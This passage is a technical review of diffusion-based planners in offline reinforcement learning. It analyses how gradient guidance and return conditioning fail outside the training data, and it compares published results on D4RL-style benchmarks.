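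Researchers often describe this danger using the data manifold, the thin surface that realistic trajectories occupy in the space of all possible arrays. *SPAR* (2026), which concerns policies that choose single actions, argues that value networks can have sharp false peaks close to the data. Following the gradient to such a peak amounts to constructing an adversarial example, and much of the guidance step points directly off the manifold.

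### A denoising run that goes wrong

Suppose a planner for HalfCheetah starts a 20-step denoising run with too large a guidance weight. In the first few steps, the plan is mostly noise and could still become many different gaits. The guide's gradient favours longer strides, which earned high returns in the recordings, but it also changes the leg angles without changing the joint velocities to match. This early push moves the plan a long way.

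At the next step, the denoising network receives an array unlike those it was trained on, because the array contains a systematic displacement as well as Gaussian noise. The network removes some of the displacement as noise and keeps the rest as part of the movement. These mistakes matter most early in the run, when ᾱᵢ is small, because estimating the clean plan involves dividing by √ᾱᵢ. An error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 1.0 in the estimated plan when ᾱᵢ = 0.01, but only 0.01 when ᾱᵢ = 0.99. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) derives this amplification for networks that predict noise, and notes that an error at one guided step corrupts the input to the next.

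By the middle of the run, the plan contains strides that appear in no recording. If the guide rates them too highly, its gradient pushes the plan further in the same direction, and the denoising network receives an even stranger plan. In the last steps, the guide can hardly move the plan, and only an accurate denoising network could bring it back. If the network fails to do so, the robot carries out the first action of an impossible movement. It may then stumble into a state that the recordings don't cover and have to plan again from there.

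### The pull of the prior

The score normally opposes this drift, because it points back towards the data. In a direction where the recordings do not vary, all the spread in the training arrays comes from noise, so the score's pull equals the displacement divided by the noise variance. A displacement of 0.5 produces a pull of about 0.6 when the noise variance is 0.8, and a pull of 50 when it is 0.01. A constant push of size g therefore balances the pull at a displacement of g times the noise variance, which shrinks to zero as the noise does. With an ideal network and very many small steps, such a push could not take a finished plan off the data manifold.

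A real planner lacks both. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, an entry displaced by 0.5 is five standard deviations from anything the network was trained on, and the network's estimate of the pull may be too weak or point the wrong way. Diffuser also takes only 20 steps in locomotion, so each push is large and the network has few steps to correct it.

In directions where the recordings do vary, the prior's pull can be too weak even if the network estimates it perfectly. In the earlier example, a plan is a single number x drawn from a standard normal distribution. The prior pulls a clean plan back with a strength of x, so a guide with a constant slope of 1 balances it at x = 1. If the guide's overestimate grows with distance, giving it a slope of 1 + 0.8x, the balance moves to x = 5. With a slope of 1 + x, there is no balance point.

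### Five standard deviations from the data

In the same example, a tilt of exp(bx) moves the mean of the plans to b, so b = 5 centres them five standard deviations from the mean of the data. Only about one recording in 3.5 million would lie beyond that point, so a dataset of a million recordings would probably contain none.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior is b²/2, or 12.5 nats, so a typical guided plan is about e¹²·⁵ ≈ 270,000 times as likely under the tilted distribution as under the prior. Picking the best of 50 unguided plans instead gives a divergence of at most 2.9 nats.

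Such a shift can be hard to notice in a long plan. A HalfCheetah plan has 736 entries. If they were independent, moving each by 0.18 standard deviations would also produce 12.5 nats, but each entry would look ordinary on its own.

A small error in the guide can make strong guidance harmful. Suppose the true expected return of plan x is x − 0.15x², and the guide is a straight line fitted to the data by least squares. The fitted line is x − 0.15, which explains 96% of the variation in expected return among the recordings. Its slope is 1, so the guidance weight ω replaces b.

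| Guidance weight | Predicted return | Real return | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 1.50 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 4.85 | 1.10 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 6.85 | −0.50 | 24.5 |

As the guidance weight ω increases, the predicted return keeps rising, but the real return peaks near ω = 3.3 and then falls. At ω = 7, the guided plans are worse than unguided ones.

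Too large a weight can also make the plans nearly identical. *How to Guide Your Flow* (2026) solves a case where the reward has a single maximum. Under the exact tilt, the variance of the samples falls in proportion to 1/ω, but adding the gradient at every step makes it fall exponentially. Stopping the guidance partway through the run kept the variance close to the target and still moved the average towards the maximum.

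### Measurements of predicted and real return

Few studies measure the gap between predicted and real return that the table illustrates. Papers on trajectory planners usually report the real return at one tuned weight and omit the guide's prediction, so the size of the gap and how fast it grows are largely unknown. The closest evidence comes from policies that generate short sequences of actions.

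*Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to imitate recorded robot manipulation in blocks of five actions, then steered them with the gradient of a Q-network. The simplest method takes this gradient at the noisy actions, although the Q-network was trained only on clean ones. Across 20 tasks, this method produced actions with higher predicted values than any other method, including picking the best of several unguided samples. But it performed poorly, and its actions were the furthest from those in the dataset.

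This is good evidence that a gradient can exploit a value network's errors, but Diffuser is less exposed to this version of the problem because its guide trains on noisy plans. Zhou and colleagues also tested a Q-network that takes noisy actions as input, which is closer to Diffuser's guide. It did clearly worse than their own method, which estimates the clean action in one large step, takes the gradient there and applies it directly to the noisy action. However, the simple gradient beat their method on the easiest task in a separate set with specified goals.

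Raising the guidance weight greatly improved their method in most environments, but too large a weight could hurt performance. *Noisy-Space Policy Gradient for Diffusion Policies in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern when value guidance acts during training, where a range of strengths works but stronger guidance harms learning. For planners, Jeon and colleagues found that the best weight varies even between tasks in the same maze, depending on how far the target is from the route the unguided planner would take. A weight tuned on one task may therefore be too large for another.

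Zhou and colleagues also varied the amount of training data for each network separately. Cutting the Q-network's data to a half or a quarter hurt performance on some tasks, but the same cut to the imitation policy's data made little difference. Errors in the value estimates therefore seem to matter more than errors in the prior in their setting.

Some failures might not show up even in a full set of curves for predicted and real return. *CriticHack* (2026) studies robot policies whose task success rises during optimisation while a specific unwanted behaviour also becomes more common.

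Several recent methods try to improve the gradient itself. *VaLoP* (Kim, 2026) evaluates the value function one denoising step ahead, where less noise leaves less uncertainty about the final sample, then carries the gradient back to the current step. This outperformed earlier value-gradient methods on image generators and robot policies. Another option is to limit how far each guided step can go. In *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance*, a 2026 paper on online learning, plain guidance outperformed no guidance on a simulated four-legged robot, and constraining each step improved performance further.

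### Detecting plans that do not survive noise

Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, proposed a test for infeasible plans that needs no description of the environment's rules. It adds noise to a plan, denoises the result and measures how far the restored plan lies from the original. The average distance is the restoration gap:

gap(τ) = E‖τ − restore(τ + σε)‖, with ε ~ 𝒩(0, I)

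A feasible plan should come back nearly unchanged because it resembles what the denoising network learned to produce, while a plan that runs through a wall should be altered. In a large maze, wall-crossing plans tended to have larger gaps, and plans with larger gaps performed worse.

The test worked best with heavy noise, at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. That much noise erases most of a plan's detail, so the gap may partly measure how unusual the plan is, whether or not it is feasible. The paper also proves a bound on false alarms and misses. But the proof assumes most of what the test should establish, which is that the score is larger for every infeasible plan than for every feasible one, by at least 4√d/σ for a plan with d entries.

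Measuring the gap takes repeated denoising, so Lee and colleagues train a network G_ψ to predict it from a noisy plan. They then steer with

∇J_φ − β∇G_ψ

where β sets how strongly the planner avoids a large predicted gap. This adds a second network whose errors the planner can exploit. When they increased the planning budget in the large maze, guidance with G_ψ began to produce adversarial plans and performance fell. This is some of the clearest evidence of exploitation in a trajectory planner, although the exploited network predicts feasibility and not return.

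The remedy uses an attribution map, which shows how much each transition contributes to the predicted gap. It penalises maps with abrupt spikes, on the assumption that a real fault involves a sequence of transitions. In the large maze, Diffuser scored 123.5, gap guidance raised this to 135.4, and adding the penalty raised it to 143.9. On two block-stacking tasks, the same three methods averaged 48.8, 58.2 and 61.0.

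### Projecting plans onto similar recordings

Lee and Choi (2025), in *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, correct the plan directly instead of adding another gradient. Their method, LoMAP, needs no further training. After a guided denoising step, it does the following:

```
1  estimate the clean plan from the noisy one
2  find the k recorded trajectories most similar to this estimate
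3  add noise to each of them, up to the current noise level
4  fit a subspace to the noisy copies
5  replace the plan with its projection onto the subspace
```

Line 2 uses 5, 10 or 20 trajectories, depending on the task. Line 4 uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, and keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variation. With 20 trajectories, the subspace has at most 20 dimensions, while a HalfCheetah plan has 736 entries. The projection in line 5 therefore removes most of the directions in which a faulty gradient could push the plan. Inpainting then restores the current state.

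Lee and Choi found that projecting only in the middle and later steps saved time and could improve the results. One likely reason is that the copies in line 3 are mostly random noise early in the run, so the subspace gives little information about the trajectories behind them. They acknowledge that staying close to the recordings may prevent useful new behaviour.

### Does the error grow with dimension?

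To motivate the projection, Lee and Choi offer a proposition about the difference between the exact gradient and the squared-error guide's gradient. It states that if the return is not constant, then at some noisy plan the difference is at least

c√d / √(1 − ᾱᵢ)

where d is the number of entries and c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. If so, long plans for complicated robots would be especially at risk.

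The proof in the paper's appendix does not establish this. It writes the difference as −E[δε] / √(1 − ᾱᵢ), where ε is the noise and

δ = exp(J) / E[exp(J)] − J

According to the proof sketch, δ has a positive mean by Jensen's inequality. But the first term of δ averages 1, so the mean is 1 − E[J], which is negative whenever the average return exceeds 1. The sign of the mean is also irrelevant, because ε is standard normal noise in the proof and has mean zero, so adding a constant to δ doesn't change E[δε].

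The factor √d comes from the typical length of ε, but noise vectors of that length point in all directions and largely cancel when averaged. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the length of E[δε] is at most the standard deviation of δ, for any d. The difference can therefore grow with √d only if that standard deviation grows at least as fast. To avoid this limit, the proof uses a noisy plan for which δ "remains well-aligned" with ε, but it doesn't show that such a plan exists.

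The error in the squared-error gradient does not always grow with dimension. It stays zero when the one-number Gaussian example is extended to d entries, because the squared-error gradient equals the exact gradient at every noise level for Gaussian data and any linear return. The error may still grow with dimension in real tasks, where returns can vary more over longer plans, but this has not yet been measured.

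### What the repairs gain

LoMAP's results do not depend on the proposition. Lee and Choi compared it with Diffuser and with restoration-gap guidance without the attribution penalty.

| Average score | Diffuser | Restoration-gap guidance | LoMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 77.5 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Maze2D, fixed goal (3 mazes) | 119.5 | 125.3 | 136.3 |
| AntMaze (4 datasets) | 13.3 | 18.2 | 34.2 |

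The locomotion gain is less certain than it looks from the averages. Two-fifths of it comes from one dataset, Hopper medium, where the score rose from 74.3 to 93.7. Lee and Choi copied Diffuser's scores from the original 2022 paper but tuned LoMAP's guidance weight and number of neighbours for each task, so tuning may explain part of the difference. The 2023 paper uses another set of published Diffuser scores, which average 75.3 overall and 58.5 on Hopper medium. The restoration-gap score of 82.5 on that dataset is 24 points above this baseline but 8 points above the 2022 one.

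The AntMaze gains are too large to dismiss this way. They are even larger with a hierarchical planner, in which one diffusion model proposes subgoals 15 steps apart and a second, low-level model plans the movements between them. LoMAP raised this planner's average from 55.3 to 86.7. Without the projection, subgoals often led through walls, so the low-level model could not follow them.

Lee and Choi also checked whether locomotion plans obeyed the simulator's physics by comparing each planned next state with the one the simulator produced. LoMAP reduced the squared error on all nine datasets, by 8% to 39%. Lee and Choi give no figures for unguided plans, so the improvement could come from correcting errors caused by the guide, the prior or both.

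### Walls that the prior ignores

Lee and Choi call inaccurate guidance the primary cause of infeasible plans, but their wall-crossing test uses no return gradient. The planner receives only a start and a goal in Maze2D and holds both fixed by inpainting, so any route through a wall comes from the prior or the inpainting.

A pair of start and goal counted as a failure if any of the plans drawn for it crossed a wall. In the large maze, Diffuser failed on 50% of pairs with 10 plans each and 66% with 30. LoMAP failed on 35% and 38%. If every plan had the same independent chance of crossing a wall, Diffuser's failure rate would have risen from 50% to about 88%. The much smaller rise suggests that some pairs cause most of the failures, perhaps because few recordings connect their starts and goals. LoMAP helps with many of these pairs but still fails on more than a third of all pairs.

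A prior can produce infeasible plans by itself. In a simpler example, *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (Ioannidis, Reda and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model only on numbers between −1 and 1, and some of its samples still fell outside that range. A smooth network tends to blur a sharp boundary. The recordings also included only successes, so the model had no examples from beyond the boundary.

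One remedy is a separate network trained on failures as well as successes. It predicts whether a plan will keep a simulated humanoid from falling, and the planner carries out the most promising of several sampled plans. The network can also use information that the diffusion model lacks. In one task, the humanoid had to step over hurdles that the diffusion model had no information about, so only the separate network could reject footsteps that would trip the humanoid.

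## How return conditioning fails outside the data

Ajay and colleagues claim that Decision Diffuser avoids distribution shift, but their argument covers only training, where every return label belongs to a recorded trajectory. During planning, the user chooses the target return, and the recordings may contain nothing like the combination of noisy plan, recent states and target return that the network receives. A return-conditioned planner can therefore start outside the data, whereas a gradient planner leaves the data when its guide moves the plan too far.

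### Requests that the recordings do not answer

The simplest way to condition outside the data is to set a target above every recorded return. Decision Diffuser's usual target of 1 is just within the data, because it is the label of the best recording, though perhaps of no other. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines higher targets for policies that choose one action at a time. The policies' actual returns closely followed the target up to about the highest return in the data, then dropped sharply. Their reliability depended on the quality of the data and the policy architecture.

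A target return can also appear in the data but never from the agent's current state. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* gives a small example with two sets of recordings. In the first set, the agent starts at a state s₀ and takes one of two actions at random. One action leads to a junction, where the agent always makes the wrong choice and gets a return of 0. In the second set, the agent starts elsewhere and makes the right choice at the junction, for a return of 1.

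In training, s₀ never occurred with a target of 1. It did occur with a target of 0, but conditioning on 0 takes the agent to the junction only half the time, and the target must then change to 1. Even this change might not help Decision Diffuser, because the planner also holds fixed a history of up to 20 states, and every recording with this history ended in failure.

Decision Diffuser keeps its target return at 1 throughout the task, although the return the agent can still collect may change. Suppose the agent can earn a reward of 1 at each of 1,000 steps, and the label is the undiscounted sum of the remaining rewards. After 750 steps, the return still available is only a quarter of its starting value. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is still 92% of its starting value, because distant rewards added little to the return at the start.

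The obtainable return can also rise. If the only reward is 1 at a goal, its discounted value is 0.02 from 400 steps away and 0.37 from 100 steps away, so a target of 1 is least realistic at the start. Meng and colleagues also use a high constant target, but their labels cover only the rewards within the planning horizon, so the target does not become unobtainable just because time passes. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* suggests that the fixed target may be why return conditioning did no better than gradient guidance in its experiments, but it does not test this explanation.

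Even a familiar target can lead outside the data if the guidance weight ω is high, because the planner then uses a noise estimate that lies beyond both of the network's predictions. The weight also amplifies errors. If the predictions with and without the label have independent errors of equal size, the error of the combined estimate is larger by a factor of

√(ω² + (ω − 1)²)

If the conditional and unconditional predictions have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in the guided prediction is about 2 times that size at a guidance weight of ω = 1.8 and almost 8 times at ω = 6. Errors that the two predictions share do not grow. An unfamiliar return target adds errors only to the conditional prediction, so it is especially harmful at a high weight.

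### How the network can respond

When the target return is outside the training data, the network may produce a plan that hardly depends on the target, reproduce the behaviour labelled with the nearest return in the data, or generate an incoherent plan. These responses should look different as the target rises above the returns in the data.

| Response | Predictions with and without the label | Return achieved |
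|---|---|---|
| Ignores the label | Nearly equal, so the guidance weight has little effect | Falls back towards the average of the recordings |
| Imitates the nearest labelled behaviour | Different, but no longer changing with the target | Levels off near the best recorded return |
| Produces an incoherent plan | Different, and still changing with the target | Falls, possibly below the average |

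Decision Diffuser computes both predictions at every denoising step, so comparing them would cost almost nothing.

The sharp drop in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* shows that those policies did not simply imitate the best recordings, but it does not show whether they ignored the label or produced incoherent actions. The point-mass experiments on stitching are clearer, because a policy given an unfamiliar target fell back on the most common recorded behaviour, as it would if it ignored the label.

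The diffusion model Decision Diffuser also produced incoherent plans when it received the sum of two gait labels, and again when Ajay and colleagues combined constraints that no trajectory could satisfy together. Each constraint label had appeared in the training data, so the incoherence came from adding their effects.

In the simulation from *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, setting the target too high lowered the average reward and made the rewards more spread out. The samples also left the 16-dimensional subspace that contained all the data. This looks like incoherence, because if the model had ignored the label, the samples would have moved back towards the ordinary data.

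The same paper steered an image generator towards target rewards from 1 to 16, using the gradient of the squared difference between the target and a learned predictor's estimate of the reward. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but widened the gap between it and the true reward. Setting a target return therefore does not protect against a predictor's errors if the planner still reaches the target by following the predictor's gradient.

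### Curved paths from straight recordings

An unfamiliar pairing of state and target does not always cause failure. In *Denoising Diffusion Planner*, Nikken, Botteghi and colleagues (2024) trained a return-conditioned planner for the end of a robot arm on 60,000 straight paths between random poses. Some of these paths ran through obstacles. The return was calculated from one of two rewards, both of which depended only on the obstacles. The sparse reward was −1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. The dense reward was also −1 in a collision, but otherwise rose gradually towards 0 with distance from the nearest obstacle.

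The planner then had to connect a start and a goal, both fixed by inpainting, on opposite sides of an obstacle. In the data, straight paths elsewhere in the workspace earned high returns, but no straight path between these two points could. Nikken and colleagues varied the target return and the planning horizon, and drew 30 paths for each combination. The longest horizon was 256 steps, eight times the length of the training paths.

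Every combination produced coherent, curved paths, so the network was still working and responding to the label. With at least 64 steps, it could generate paths that avoided the obstacle. Under the dense reward, the target return controlled the clearance, but too high a target kept paths farther from the obstacle than necessary. A 32-step path at a constant distance from the obstacle has a return of −0.01 if that distance is about 0.17, in the paper's units, and −0.001 if it is about 0.22, so the higher target requires almost 30% more clearance. The sparse reward allowed no such control because every collision-free path has a return of 0, and many of the paths generated with it clipped the obstacle's corners.

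The paths also stopped short of the goal, and doubling the horizon from 128 to 256 steps hardly helped. Nikken and colleagues suspected that a single fixed goal state had too little influence on such a long plan. Fixing the last two states at the goal brought the paths closer, but fixing ten worked no better than fixing five.

On a real arm with two obstacles, the planner with the dense reward often lingered in place before crossing the smaller obstacle. Waiting at a safe distance earns a high return because the return label does not measure progress, so the plans met their target even when they delayed progress. This failure differs from any in the table. Adding a gradient towards the goal solved it. These results come from plotted paths and videos, without success rates, so they show what the planner can do but not how reliably.

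### Returns earned by luck

A model that has learned the data perfectly can still miss its target return. In the Gaussian example, a target of 3 yielded an average of only 1.5 because the model treated the other half as luck, and more data would not change this.

Luck can also make the planner choose the wrong action. One example in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* is a single decision between two actions that are equally common in the recordings. The first always returns slightly less than 1, say 0.9, while the second returns 1 with a probability of 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Only the second has ever returned 1, so a policy with a target of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.1 on average. Lowering the target to 0.9 makes the policy choose the first action.

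In another case, no target return makes the planner reliably choose the better of two actions. The good action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9, but the demonstrator chose it only 10% of the time. The bad action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.1, and the demonstrator chose it the other 90% of the time. Half of the recordings with a return of 1 therefore contain the good action, and half contain the bad one. A target of 1 gives an average return of 0.5, although always choosing the good action would give 0.9. The only other recorded return is 0, which is a worse target.

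A guidance weight above 1 helps in the second case because it reduces the influence of the demonstrator's habits. With ω = 1.8, the exact tilt selects the good action 85% of the time, and the average return is 0.78. No weight can help in the first case, because the safe action has never returned 1.

A guide trained by squared error predicts average returns, so it would rate the better action higher in both cases. This advantage disappears when the plan includes the lucky outcome. Diffuser generates future states as well as actions, so it can generate a plan in which a risky action happens to succeed, and the guide then rates that success rather than the action's average return.

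Suppose a risky push has a 10% chance of a return of 5 and otherwise returns 0, while a safe push always returns 2. If both are equally common in the data, tilting whole trajectories by exp(J) gives the risky push a weight of 0.9 + 0.1e⁵ ≈ 15.7 and the safe push a weight of e² ≈ 7.4. The planner then chooses the risky push 68% of the time, although its average return is only 0.5, and the push succeeds in nearly all of those plans. A guidance weight of 0.1 reduces the share of risky pushes to 47%, but a tilt that weak barely steers the planner.

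### Random actions in the block-push task

Ajay and colleagues tested the effect of randomness in their block-push task under torque control. At each step, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one with probability p. They collected a separate dataset for each value of p and measured how often the cube reached the circle.

| Probability of a random action | Imitation | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser | CQL |
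|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 | 84.7 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| 0.05 | 49.3 | 77.3 | 63.2 | 61.8 |
| 0.10 | 25.8 | 53.2 | 52.3 | 51.2 |
| 0.15 | 15.1 | 41.3 | 41.6 | 42.2 |

Decision Diffuser's 12-point lead over Diffuser disappears by p = 0.10. Ajay and colleagues attribute Decision Diffuser's decline to return conditioning, which cannot distinguish a high return due to good actions from one due to chance.

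Much of the decline must have another cause, because the imitation policy, which does not use returns, also lost 40 points. An episode lasts 60 steps, so p = 0.15 means about nine random actions per episode, which makes the task harder for any method. CQL's decline is a better measure of this added difficulty, since its value estimates average over chance outcomes. CQL and Diffuser each lost 31 points, while Decision Diffuser lost 43. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that Diffuser's preference for lucky transitions hurt its performance further.

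The additional 12 points that Decision Diffuser lost fit the explanation about luck, but the difference is less than twice its standard error. Decision Diffuser's inverse dynamics model, which Diffuser lacks, may also have contributed. If the datasets recorded the intended action when a random one replaced it, the model would have learned the wrong actions for some transitions. A clearer test would keep Decision Diffuser's state-only design and change only the steering method.

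### When return conditioning finds a good policy

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* also proves a positive result for policies that choose one action at a time. It assumes unlimited data, a network that fits them exactly, episodes of H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. The policy's target in state s is f(s), and three further conditions apply:

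- **Return coverage.** From every initial state s₁, the recorded behaviour earns exactly f(s₁) with probability at least ρ.
- **Near determinism.** Each action in each state has a usual reward and next state, and the probability that either differs is at most δ.
- **Consistency.** The target falls by the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

Under these conditions,

average target − average return achieved ≤ δ(1/ρ + 2)H²

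In a deterministic environment δ is 0, so the policy achieves its target. If the target is also the best achievable return from each initial state, the policy is optimal. With H = 10, ρ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. The bound quickly becomes useless as randomness grows. For a 60-step task with δ = 0.05, the bound is at least 540, while the return cannot exceed 60. Return conditioning may still work in that case, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

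In a deterministic environment, coverage and consistency also keep the requested return within the data. If some recording earned the target from the start, then after each step some recording has earned the remaining target from the new state. Decision Diffuser's constant target violates consistency whenever the agent receives a reward, so the guarantee would not cover it even if the theorem extended from policies to planners.

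Return conditioning can require a very large dataset to cover the returns it targets. In one of the paper's deterministic examples, the policy prefers the better first action only when the target return is above H/2, and the recorded behaviour earns such a return with a probability of at most 10^(−H/2). With H = 20, learning the right choice would take around ten billion recordings. Dynamic programming needs only enough recordings to cover the individual transitions.

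A test with a point moving on a plane shows the same difficulty. The recordings were random walks that drifted away from a goal region in the centre. When the region had a reward of 1 and a ring around it had a reward of −1, few if any recordings had a positive return, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve one. They did well when the reward increased smoothly towards the goal, though not as well as IQL.

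### How the error grows with the target

For diffusion models, *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* bounds the difference between a target reward a and the average reward of the generated samples. It assumes that each sample has D entries but lies in a d-dimensional linear subspace, where the data follow a Gaussian distribution. The reward is linear within the subspace and falls as a sample moves away from it. (The paper adds this penalty to the reward, but its theorem requires subtracting it.) A linear model learns the reward from n₂ samples with noisy labels, then labels a larger set of n₁ samples for training the diffusion model. With high probability,

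a − average reward ≤ E₁ + E₂ + E₃

E₁ comes from errors in the learned reward. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n₂, and its bound grows in proportion to the target once the target is large. E₃ is the average penalty for leaving the subspace. E₂ is the diffusion model's error within the subspace, and if the covariance of the data there is known, it is at most of the order of

max(a, d) · a · (d²D + D²d)^(1/6) · n₁^(−1/6)

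This bound grows linearly with the target while a is below d, and quadratically once a exceeds d. Below d, doubling the target doubles the bound, and offsetting that would take 2⁶ = 64 times as many samples. Above d, doubling the target quadruples the bound, and offsetting that would take 4⁶ = 4,096 times as many. This is an upper limit, so the actual error may grow more slowly. A planner's data are also unlikely to be Gaussian with a linear reward, so the threshold at a = d is not a practical rule for choosing targets.

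*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) obtains a related guarantee without fitting a reward model or generating extra labels. The shortfall still depends on a coefficient that measures the mismatch between the data and the distribution specified by the target. The newer theory therefore needs fewer assumptions, but its guarantee is still weaker when the target return is rare in the data.

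### Choosing an achievable target

The simplest remedy is to tune the target return. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* tried 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 times the maximum return for one of its policies and reported the best result. Tuning solves the case with a safe action and a gamble, but not the case where the demonstrator rarely chose the good action. It also requires trials in the environment, and a single tuned value cannot adjust to changes during an episode.

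A planner could instead subtract each reward from the target as the agent receives it. If the labels are discounted, the new target is (old target − reward) / γ. This works when the agent earns reward as fast as the original target requires. If an undiscounted episode offers at most 50 in each half, an agent that starts with a target of 100 and earns 30 in the first half has a target of 70 for the second, which is 20 more than it can earn. A stretch of low reward can therefore leave the planner with a target that no recorded trajectory supports. With discounted labels, the repeated division by γ also magnifies the shortfall, by a factor of 2.7 after 100 steps with γ = 0.99.

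*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R²CSL, a method that sets a new target in every state by estimating the highest return that the recordings contain from that state. In the junction example, the target would be 0 at s₀ and 1 at the junction. The agent would succeed half the time, whereas it never succeeds when rewards are subtracted from an initial target.

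They prove that, with ideal estimates, this policy is at least as good as any policy with a consistent target drawn from the data. In a deterministic environment, this is because the best recorded return from each new state is at least as high as what remains of the previous target, so the agent cannot lose by switching to it. The result can reverse when outcomes are random. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, the best recorded return is the gamble's 1, so R²CSL would always gamble, while a consistent target of 0.9 would lead to the safe action.

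R²CSL outperformed earlier return-conditioned policies in tests that included D4RL locomotion and AntMaze. Liu and colleagues also prove that a version that looks further ahead can find the best policy within the data, which previously required dynamic programming. R²CSL chooses one action at a time, but its target depends only on the state and the time step, so a planner like Decision Diffuser could use the same target.

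Penalising unfamiliar states during training does not solve the problem of an unachievable target. Meng and colleagues add a penalty for the squared distance between each recorded state and the planner's reconstruction of it from a noisy trajectory. By the mixing formula for noise, the squared distance over a whole trajectory equals

((1 − ᾱᵢ) / ᾱᵢ) · ‖ε − ε_θ‖²

This loss is the ordinary denoising error with more weight on the noisier levels. It may improve reconstructions, but all its return labels come from recorded trajectories, so it gives the network no information about target returns beyond the data.

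### Removing luck from the label

Another approach changes what the label measures. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* labels the diffusion model's training data with predicted rewards plus a little noise (variance 1/D), instead of the noisy observed rewards. The noise is added for the proof, while using predictions removes most of the luck from the labels. If the luck in the Gaussian example had a variance of 1/64 instead of 1, a target of 3 would yield 2.95 on average instead of 1.5.

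For a planner, this would mean labelling each recording with its predicted average return. The labels would then include the predictor's errors, and Decision Diffuser would lose part of its advantage of not needing a value estimate. The prediction must also use only what the agent controls, such as its current state and action. A predictor that uses the whole trajectory would still give a high label to a trajectory in which a risky push succeeded by luck.

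Ajay and colleagues propose conditioning on information about future states instead of returns. They cite policies that learn a compact representation of the future and condition on a prediction of it. They expect this change to make Decision Diffuser more robust to randomness, but they did not test it. Future states can also result from luck. If the cube reached the circle because of a random action, conditioning on its position there would credit the agent's own action, just as conditioning on a high return would. The method can help only if the agent's actions usually bring about the predicted future.

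## Measured comparisons of the two methods

No published comparison shows that one kind of guidance is better overall. Return conditioning scored higher in 2022, but another change to the planner seems to account for most of its lead. In a much larger study, each method beat the other on some tasks. Both usually did worse than sampling with selection, in which the planner draws several unguided plans and carries out the one that a value network rates highest.

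### The locomotion scores from 2022

Ajay and colleagues report a locomotion average of 81.8 for Decision Diffuser and 75.3 for Diffuser. The Diffuser figure comes from the conference version of Janner and colleagues' paper. The 77.5 cited earlier comes from the December 2022 revision, in which the Hopper medium score changed most. Against the revised scores, Decision Diffuser's lead shrinks from 6.5 points to 4.3, but it is ahead on all nine datasets instead of eight, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

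The lead is still weak evidence about guidance, because the planners differ in many other ways. Decision Diffuser generates only states, plans 100 steps ahead instead of 32, and takes 100 denoising steps instead of 20. It also trains for 2 million steps instead of 500,000 and halves the sampling variance.

### Replacing only the gradient

To test inverse dynamics, Ajay and colleagues used a baseline planner that is return-conditioned and models states and actions jointly. Its design is close to Diffuser's, so comparing the two also helps to isolate the effect of guidance. They made this comparison on three Hopper datasets.

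| Hopper dataset | Diffuser, as Ajay and colleagues report it | Diffuser, revised scores | Same design with a target return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 103.3 | 111.3 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 74.3 | 66.3 |
| Medium-replay | 96.8 | 93.6 | 76.5 |
| Average | 87.6 | 90.4 | 84.7 |

Ajay and colleagues point out that return conditioning improves two of the three scores. It also lowers the third by 20 points, so the average falls by 2.9. Compared with the revised scores, return conditioning is 8 points worse on Hopper medium instead of better, and its average is 5.7 lower. The only remaining gain is on medium-expert, where Diffuser's guidance weight was so low that the comparison may be between a target return and almost no guidance.

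Decision Diffuser averages 97.0 on the same datasets, so leaving the actions out of the diffusion adds 12.3 points, which is more than Decision Diffuser's entire lead over Diffuser. The paper does not report uncertainties for the intermediate planner or whether that planner kept Diffuser's shorter horizon, so even this ablation may change more than the guidance.

In the block-push results under torque control, Diffuser (72.4%) and the return-conditioned planner with joint states and actions (71.8%) did about equally well, both far behind Decision Diffuser. Ajay and colleagues do not make this comparison. Here too, changing the guidance made no visible difference, but removing the actions improved the results substantially.

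### A study of more than 6,000 models

*What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* compares the two methods within one planner. The paper first searches for the best overall design by grid search and manual tuning, then changes one component at a time. The resulting planner generates only states and can skip time steps; with a stride of 25, for example, neighbouring states in the plan are 25 environment steps apart.

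For gradient guidance, they tuned the weight between 0.001 and 10 on each task. For return conditioning, they tuned the weight between 1 and 6 and the target return between 0.5 and 1.5. Selection needed no per-task tuning. If tuning in the simulator favoured any method, it favoured the two guided ones.

The table gives each method's average at the stride that suited it best in each task family.

| Steering | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
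|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 | 68.3 | 64.5 |
| Reward gradient | 127.3 | 71.3 | 62.3 |
| Target return | 93.5 | 57.1 | 88.6 |
| Selection | 163.6 | 83.2 | 83.8 |

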